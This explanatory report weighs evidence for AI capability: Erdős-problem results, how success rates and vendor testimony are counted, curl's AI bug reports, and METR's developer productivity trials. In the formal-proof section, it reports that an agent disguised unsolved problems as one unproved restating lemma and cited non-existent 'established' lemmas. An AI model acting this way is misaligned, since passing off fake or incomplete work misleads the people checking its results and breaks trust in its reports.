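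The number fell from 13 to four because the other problems had already been solved. For five of the 13, Aletheia had located a published solution. For another four, it had found its own solution, and the team later discovered an older one. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but that number fell as they asked more experts and searched more of the literature, which they found harder than checking the proofs. Their experts thought none of the remaining four would make a research paper by itself.

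*From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving things, because the 13 include both new solutions and retrieved ones, and the 700 rely on the website's labels, which nobody had independently checked. The figure could also be too low, since Aletheia's own check discarded 488 answers before the human graders saw them, and some of those may have been right.

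Feng and colleagues gave these figures prominence on Tao's advice. They relate the figures to the common claim that AI is speeding up science, which they think often rests on one-sided evidence. People cite cases where AI reached a result faster than a person would have, but leave out the hours experts spent reading wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching old journals for a solution that the AI might have reproduced without credit.

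### Problem 333

While DeepMind's team was still checking, two men in their early 20s were working through the same list.

 

Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time an LLM had by itself resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved before.

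A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto accepted the correction and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. It was the second time this had happened to him, and he called it "quite gut-wrenching".

Aletheia had already identified the published solution to Problem 333 in its December run. The pair had no way of knowing this because Feng and colleagues were holding back their results until they had the complete picture. Withholding results can mislead others even when researchers have good reasons to wait.

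Barreto and Price had more success within two weeks. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether his first version answered the question Erdős had intended. A further answer from GPT-5.2 Pro resolved this, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a formal proof two days later. A forum member with a record of finding old solutions to supposedly new results searched for an earlier solution and found none. Barreto, who is one of Feng's co-authors, has since stressed that the argument closely follows earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

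### What the May sweep counted

DeepMind's next large count avoided some of these difficulties by requiring proofs in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had by then written in Lean. The agent could make up to 3,000 rounds of attempts at each statement. It proved or disproved nine (2.5%). On a separate set of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, it proved 44 (about 9%).

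Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but people still have to decide what to count. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements belonged to seven numbered problems, because some problems have several parts. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one interprets "density", and two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant. "Nine of 353" is therefore an accurate count of formal statements but overstates the number of Erdős problems resolved.

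The cost per solution also depends on the failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues give an inference cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Only nine of the 353 attempts succeeded, so if failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each solved statement cost about 39 times the per-problem figure.

They also tested a much simpler agent, which solved all nine problems too, though it cost more on the harder ones. This is useful because it shows that these proofs didn't need a complex agent. But it gives no success rate for the simple agent, because they tried it only on the nine problems the full agent had already solved.

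When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a random sample of the failures, they found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that didn't exist. If these answers had been written in ordinary prose, a lazy reader could have mistaken either kind for a solution.

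The published literature looks very different from these sweeps. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers in which AI made a substantive contribution and lists 717 open problems that they address. The papers report full resolutions of 510 of them (71%). That figure is fine as a summary of published work, but it would be a very poor estimate of how often AI solves an open problem, because mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem on which neither they nor the AI made progress.

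### Success rates in autumn 2026

When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October, it did not say how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number at about 4,000, which means about 9% led to a publishable result. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

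October's 6% success rate and January's 1% or 2% come from different lists of problems, so comparing them directly may understate the progress. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 problems on October's list as major open problems, and they count 90 of the solved ones among an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. January's successes were mostly obscure questions. Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive", but note that it is below the 45% that accompanied an earlier OpenAI announcement. That gap may be due more to the choice of problems than to the model.

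The number of tries per problem matters as well as the number of problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. Leech and colleagues say the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they think rules out enormous teams of agents. These details make it much harder to attribute the results to thousands of hidden tries at each problem. The record is still incomplete because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

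Adamczewski and Bloom's September test provides the most complete recent record for the Erdős problems. Besides the official run, in which GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures, they made many extra attempts with the same model, often on larger budgets. Across all of these it solved five. One was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. The model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two different selections from them may have the same sum.

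If a company had made all these attempts and announced only the five solutions, the announcement would have been true and spectacular. Adamczewski and Bloom instead list the extra solutions separately and say that nobody should read them as a score. They also exclude a disproof of Problem 1 that the model found during the official run, because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per counted solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

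GPT-6 Astra's success rate varies widely with the problems it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose writers already know the answers. A pre-release version scored 3% on Bloom's open conjectures.

### What a low average leaves open

A success rate like 3% is an average over a list of problems, so it provides very little information about any one of them. Sceptics sometimes cite such a rate, but it isn't a reason to doubt that a striking success was real or that there will be another.

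If a model tries 600 open problems once each and solves nine, it might have a 1.5% chance of solving each problem, or a 90% chance on ten of them and no chance on the other 590. The first pass can't distinguish these cases. A second pass over the unsolved problems would, because it would produce about nine more solutions in the first case and about one in the second.

The evidence is much closer to the second picture. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that he knew of three separate attempts to use leading models on every Erdős problem at once. He said they had produced minor observations and found a few old solutions, but AI had not solved any further problems alone, and the easy ones had already been solved.

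Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts show the same unevenness within a list of hard problems. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in six out of six attempts, Problem 126 in four out of four, Problem 1 in two out of four, and two others in one out of three each. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 other problems. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If its chance of success had been 7% on every problem, the odds against solving Problem 74 six times in six attempts would have been about seven million to one. Problem 74 was easy for this model, however hard it had been for people. The repeated attempts are also better evidence than the scores are that GPT-6 Astra surpasses the other four models, which all failed on both Problem 74 and Problem 126.

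Tao compared unsolved maths problems to walls in a dark mountain range, from three feet to a mile high. AI tools are like machines that can jump two metres. They clear all the low walls quickly and then appear to stop, and nobody can see how many of the remaining walls are only slightly higher. He expected the next big advance in models to bring a few more within reach. Two months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which few people would have counted among the easier problems.

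So a 3% average isn't evidence against the disproof of Problem 1, which Lean has checked. Past failures are also weak evidence about which problem will be solved next. By the exact version of the rule of three, three failures on one problem are compatible with a success chance of up to 63% on each try, even if the model and the budget stay the same. Even a low success rate is likely to produce news when the list of problems is long. At 1.5% per problem, the chance of at least one success among 600 is over 99.9%.

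The reverse inference, from one hard success to many, is no safer. Mathematicians judge a problem's difficulty by how long people have been stuck on it, but they may have been stuck because everyone overlooked a small change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can be true even of famous problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* similarly says that the unit distance result and others like it "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. To learn more than that, Epoch AI has sorted a separate collection of open problems into tiers by how significant mathematicians consider them. Unlike a single average, success rates for each tier would show whether models are solving more of the important problems or only more of the minor ones.

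## Interests, early access and statements against interest

A report of one success leaves out the failed attempts and what the same witness would have said about a worse system. Someone who praises every new model will sometimes be right, but their praise can't help a reader tell good models from bad ones.

### Praise from promoters and concessions from critics

Suppose that a promoter would praise a strong model 95% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. The praise then multiplies the odds that the model is strong by

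P(praise | strong) / P(praise | weak) = 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. Suppose a critic would concede that a model is capable 50% of the time if it is strong and 5% of the time if it is weak. The critic's concession then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. The four possible reports have very different effects on a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is strong.

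| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| The promoter praises the model | 1.2 | 23% |
| The promoter declines to praise it | 0.25 | 6% |
| The critic concedes its ability | 10 | 71% |
| The critic concedes nothing | 0.53 | 12% |

It would take favorable testimony from 14 independent promoters to match the evidence from one critic's concession, and promoters who attended the same event or read the same briefing aren't independent. A promoter's disappointment, however, is worth taking seriously.

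An enthusiast who sincerely finds something to love in every model has the same ratio as someone paid to praise them all. A witness with an interest can still be useful. An employee who would praise a strong model 95% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time has a ratio of 9.5. An interest weakens testimony to the extent that it raises the chance of praise for a weak model. Nobody has measured that chance for any of the witnesses below, and my percentages for the promoter and the critic would be guesses if applied to a real person. A reader can get a rough idea by checking whether the witness has ever criticised the same company's products.

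### How access, money and audiences affect reports

Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it invited five developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Simon Willison. Willison (2025) disclosed that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, and that the five were paid for a couple of hours spent trying the models while a professional crew filmed them. OpenAI chose these testers, paid them and gave them early access. In its launch announcement, OpenAI also cited unnamed early testers, who it said had noticed the model's better grasp of spacing, typography and white space in web design.

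A company that chooses which testers to quote can make their praise nearly worthless as evidence, even if every tester is honest. Suppose each tester would praise a strong model 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. Praise from a single tester is then about 2.7 times as likely if the model is strong, which makes it useful evidence. But if the company asks ten testers and quotes whoever was pleased, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable quotation for a weak model and a nearly 100% chance for a strong one. A published favourable quotation is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely if the model is strong.

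Browne, who makes videos about AI, was one of the five whose praise later caused trouble. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he loved GPT-5, many users hated it, and people called him a shill. He then made a follow-up video, which the blog describes as an apology that isn't really one, because the released GPT-5 differed from the one he had tested. If that account is right, Browne stood by his description of the preview but no longer offered it as a guide to the released product.

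There are reasons besides interest to discount early testers' testimony. They may have a different version from the one the public gets, and a couple of hours is too short to find many faults. They may also care about different things from other users. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman called GPT-5's launch botched after a backlash over the model's colder persona, which forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. A user who missed GPT-4o's warmth and a programmer who admired GPT-5's code could both have been right.

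Audiences also influence what commentators say. Birchtree thought Browne had concluded from the abuse that being genuine wasn't worth it. Even commentators who have never dealt with an AI company have a reason to express excitement about AI if their followers enjoy it, or to hold back praise if their followers loathe AI.

Companies have a strong motive to seek out eminent mathematicians in particular. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), said the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death". In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), he says the laboratories are using mathematics to attract investment.

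Praise from someone who later joins the company is harder to interpret. In May 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto praised an OpenAI proof in a paper that accompanied the company's announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. The hope of a job can improve someone's opinion of a company, but a high opinion of its work is also a good reason to take a job there, and the dates fit both explanations. Noga Alon of Princeton says that first-rate mathematicians have moved to AI companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". Giving up an academic career is some evidence that a person believes in the technology, though high pay weakens that evidence.

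### Daniel Stenberg's changing verdicts

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has judged AI bug reports in public for long enough that readers can compare his verdicts. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that worthless AI reports of security flaws were hurting and exhausting his team. On 1 February 2026 the team closed its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws, because of worthless reports.

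By then he had praised other AI tools. In September 2025 a researcher called Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 suspected problems, most of them found with an AI analyser called ZeroPath. This surprised Stenberg, because the project already ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they reported. The team merged about 50 fixes from the list. In spring 2026 he wrote that the project was getting large numbers of good reports instead of junk, and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to at least its level before the flood of AI reports.

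These concessions went against his interests. He had complained loudly about AI reports, and some of his readers still urged him to ignore anything that involved AI. Every valid report also exposes a mistake in a program he is personally invested in and adds to his workload, which by then was so heavy that his wife worried about his hours.

Stenberg's record also makes his criticism of Mythos more credible, because someone who had spent months praising rival AI tools was unlikely to dismiss Mythos out of hostility to AI. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but he also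 called AI analysers significantly better than any traditional ones.

Stenberg's evidence about Mythos was limited, though. He never received the access Anthropic had offered, so another person ran the scan and sent him the results. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, which left fewer easy bugs to find. Stenberg pointed out both facts himself and acknowledged that Mythos might do much better on other programs. His post is good evidence of what one scan found in curl, but much weaker evidence that Mythos is no great advance.

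After Stenberg reported the single finding, many people repeated the claim that curl is among the most closely scrutinised programs. He replied that this might be true, but curl still had bugs and security problems. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The team rated one of them high, a grade it had given only two others since 2021. Some of the 22 may have entered the code after May, but a short list from one scan was clearly a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

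Stenberg reports counts as well as opinions, so readers can compare the tools without relying on his adjectives.

| When | Reports | What curl's team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Over 200 suspected problems in Rogers's first list | About 50 fixes |
| Spring 2026 | All incoming security reports | About 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | Five vulnerabilities claimed by Mythos | One vulnerability, one ordinary bug |
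| November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities claimed by Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

The last row shows that 91% of the reports from Anthropic's scanner identified real problems, but 89% of the claimed vulnerabilities weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic could truthfully quote only the first figure, and a critic only the second. Stenberg gives both sides, saying that the reports are high in quality but describe bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. In one case the scanner had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

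Stenberg has an interest here too, since his team decides how serious the flaws in its own program are. The team had recently raised its threshold for counting a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability, which would reduce the scanner's score. But since late October it has handled minor reports in public, where anyone can read them and dispute the team's decisions.

### What the Fields medallists conceded

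On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists including himself. They accept that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" but object to the conduct of AI companies. They argue that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. They also complain that solutions often appear in a rush, with no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises questions of plagiarism.

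The medallists' concession is only partly against their interest. They are angry with AI companies, so it would have been convenient for them to call the proofs wrong or trivial. But their complaint partly depends on the concession, because they would have much less reason to fear the "mass production" of results if the models couldn't solve major problems. A critic who wants to raise an alarm has some motive to accept a high estimate of what AI can do, so this concession should get a lower likelihood ratio than one from a critic who had staked their reputation on the models being weak.

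The signatories' expertise is a better reason to believe them, since many of them can judge major results in their own fields. But their 25 signatures count for less than 25 independent judgments, because the text grew out of a week of discussions among them. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) put the total at over 7,000 signatures a week later. Those signatures show how widely mathematicians share the complaint, but they add little evidence about the proofs. The declaration also gives no success rate or estimate of how much AI helps a working mathematician.

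Tao's position shows why it helps to separate opinions about a company from opinions about its models. He appeared in an OpenAI promotional video in the spring. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that Tao later had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and said the situation had become much worse. He had come to think less of the companies, but the declaration he signed describes their models as dramatically better. Gowers didn't sign, as he explained in a post, although he too thinks highly of what the models have done. The list of signatories is a poor guide to who thinks the models are capable.

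Another group of mathematicians tried to remove any suspicion of commercial interest. On 16 September, 42 Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the pace of AI development, stating in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) answers the charge that such worries are company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of progress independently. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

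The rule against ties to AI companies makes it hard to dismiss the signatories as promoters, but it doesn't make them disinterested, since AI may affect their own profession. The rule may also leave the panel without some of the most useful knowledge, because people who have worked with these companies are more likely to have seen unreleased systems or to know how a result came about.

### When interest stops mattering

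Readers can assess an argument whose premises are public without trusting the person who makes it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, and cites computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb fully. His job gives him a motive to make this argument, but readers can check the history and decide whether the conclusion follows. His prediction requires more trust, because it relies partly on his judgement.

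Proofs allow a much stricter check. When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, it released a companion paper in which nine mathematicians, including Gowers and Tsimerman, commented on the work. On the face of it, they resemble the GPT-5 testers, because their comments were part of OpenAI's announcement and one of them took a job at the company two months later.

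A mathematician who publicly vouches for a false proof can expect other experts to find the error, and the embarrassment would be lasting. Even a friend of the company is therefore unlikely to endorse a false proof. If each of the nine would endorse a correct proof 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 95, compared with 1.2 for the promoter's praise. The nine also produced a streamlined human version of the argument, which is easier for other mathematicians to check. Once enough independent readers have checked it, the motives of the nine no longer affect whether anyone should believe the theorem.

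Readers still have to take their opinions about its importance partly on trust. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that no previous AI-generated proof had come close. Tsimerman called it "an intimidating construction". No program can verify such judgements, but later work can support them by showing that the ideas are useful. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

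## Whether users can tell how much AI helps them: the software trials

A user with no stake in an AI company can still be wrong about how much its model helps. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one field experiment, its own, that had both measured people's gains and asked them to estimate those gains.

### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

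Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use generative AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished each task to their project's usual standard and reported how long it had taken. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces. METR avoided this by having the developers define each task before the coin flip.

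The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The coin allowed AI for 136 of them and ruled it out for 110. METR wanted to estimate

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saves time. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and METR corrected for this by using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
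|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| METR's measurement | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. It took 119, and afterwards they believed it had taken about 80. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval, a 2% slowdown, is 22 percentage points from the roughly 20% speedup they remembered. The outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although METR had offered to pay them for accuracy.

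The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, and METR relied on their reports of how long each task had taken. But they were wrong about how AI affected their speed.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

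Those causes limit how far the result applies. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up the same developers they had studied. The 19% slowdown is a measurement of AI's usefulness in early 2025. The gap between what the developers experienced and what they remembered is harder to dismiss as out of date, because it concerns people's judgement as well as the software.

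### Why experience doesn't correct the estimate

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein for studying skilled people at work. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and that the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. They also concluded that how a judgement feels is a poor guide to its accuracy.

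The developers in METR's trial met both conditions when they judged how long a job would take, because they had finished many similar jobs and seen how long each one took. They had learned much less from experience about the effect of AI. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI doesn't find out whether it would have taken 90 minutes or three hours without it.

Good records would help less than one might expect, because tasks vary so much. METR needed 246 tasks to estimate the slowdown with an interval of 2% to 39%. The average developer contributed only about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the data, so an interval based on those alone should be roughly four times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A developer who kept perfect records and flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task could therefore conclude only that its effect on their time was between a 36% reduction and a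 121% increase. That range includes both the 20% saving developers remembered and the 19% slowdown METR measured. The tools also change every few months, so whatever a developer does learn may soon be out of date.

The missing comparison is only part of the explanation, because people also misjudge how long they take with AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied small tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or editing a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and other people did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for unaided work were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. For work with AI, the prediction was 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. The predicted saving was therefore 56 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, people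 using AI were ten seconds slower, partly because writing the prompt took so long.

However, participants found the work easier with AI, rating their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale. If people judge time by effort, easier work will seem faster even when it isn't. A review in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) similarly suggests that the sense of ease in programming with AI may partly reflect lower mental engagement. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, but METR couldn't tell whether they had accepted slower work in exchange.

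A little practice with AI didn't correct the error. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI, those people became more convinced that AI saved time on the easy tasks that followed. They chose it for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started by working alone. In their other paper on these experiments, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), frequent AI users misjudged its time savings by about as much as other participants did. However, a few minutes with a chatbot is weak evidence about the effects of months with a coding agent, and long practice may bring real gains that this experiment could not detect.

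Users sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), hired programmers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%. More often, users overestimate the help. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that neutral and negative results were more common in objective measurements than in users' perceptions. But subtracting 40 points from every programmer's estimate would be a mistake, because that gap comes from a single trial of experts working on their own code.

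### When developers wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported in February that the trial had gone wrong. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR again had them describe each task before it randomly decided whether they could use AI. This time it paid them $50 an hour.

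The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so someone who trusted randomized trials and ignored users' reports would have concluded that AI still helped experienced programmers little.

METR (2026) considered these figures unreliable, largely because of what participants had told it. More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so some of those most enthusiastic about AI never joined. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

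A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose that a developer has ten jobs, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so the average saving across all ten is 38%. Any job the developer submits has an even chance of being done by hand. Spending ten hours on something AI could do in two is a lot to ask for $50 an hour, so the developer holds back three of the four best jobs. The trial then covers seven jobs, and their average saving is

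(6 × 10% + 1 × 80%) / 7 = 20%.

Suppose a second developer has ten similar jobs and would save 60% on each, but refuses to take part. The average saving for the two developers is then 49%, but the trial's estimate is still 20%.

The coin flip makes the jobs done with AI similar to the jobs done without it, so 20% is correct for the seven jobs in the trial. But it can't correct for the absence of the jobs on which AI helps most, or of the developer who stayed away.

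Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the long, tedious tasks, the ones completed without AI would be unusually quick, and the comparison would understate how much AI helped. Other developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

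One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks the lower pay also discouraged some people from taking part and from submitting some tasks, but it attributes the problem mainly to higher expectations of AI.

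So the participants' reports corrected the experiment. This doesn't contradict the first trial, because the developers were in a good position to know which tasks they had held back, and telling METR about them didn't require estimating AI's average effect.

The developers' reports are less useful for estimating the size of the missing gains. Developers who held tasks back expected AI to help, but in early 2025 developers had expected help that didn't come. They are much less likely to imagine a difference between two hours and 20 hours than the 20 minutes or so at stake in a typical task from the first trial, but nobody timed the withheld tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

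### Speed and value

Even a user who could perfectly time a job with and without AI might give a misleading answer about productivity, because people with AI choose different work. Terence Tao estimates that his current papers would take five times as long without AI, but he told Patel that productivity isn't really a single quantity. His papers now contain much more code and many more pictures, because a plot that once took him hours takes minutes. In the past he would have described the plot in words. He still works on the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

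One of the world's leading mathematicians says AI lets him write his current papers five times faster, but that it would save him little time on the kind he used to write. A journalist could truthfully report either claim without the other.

METR (2026) calls these uplift on new tasks and uplift on old tasks. Employers and policymakers want to know a third quantity, the uplift in value, which is how much more valuable a person's output is for the same working time. METR's example is a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes in the same day.

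With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value depends on how much the extra code changes are worth. If value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

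| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The order is always the same under METR's assumptions. Value rises by at least the uplift on old tasks, because people can do their old work faster and use the time saved for something else. It rises by at most the uplift on new tasks, because people would not do some of that work if AI had not made it faster. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*, where people divide their time among tasks to get the most value from it. To do that, people need to know where AI helps them. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they know this, and METR accepts that the order could sometimes be reversed in practice.

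In METR's May 2026 survey, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but at most twofold in value. METR had expected a larger gap between the two, because a small amount of new work that AI makes quick can produce a huge speed figure. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website hardly matters.

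The value figures are probably too high as well. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they corrected their estimates because they knew about its earlier findings, but concedes that they may have corrected too far or may do work that AI helps with less. Respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial, which was under way that month, measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong.

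Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains. METR thought the two with public work had overstated theirs, and it was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew about AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than greater value. It had too little information about the last two. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims as a tenfold gain in value, but it disproved at most two and relied on its own judgement for the rest.

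The survey is also a poor guide to technical workers in general. METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Two of the survey's questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't, so even careful respondents may not have a stable number in mind. METR suspects that Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have a similar upward bias, because people tend to answer in terms of speed.

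### From more code to more software

Researchers can count what developers produce instead of asking them for estimates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The researchers combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption may have been using AI privately.

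The gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing a product. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more batches of code changes, worked on 50% more projects, and put out 30% more releases. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. A programmer who reports writing eight times as much code may be right, yet be releasing only a little more software.

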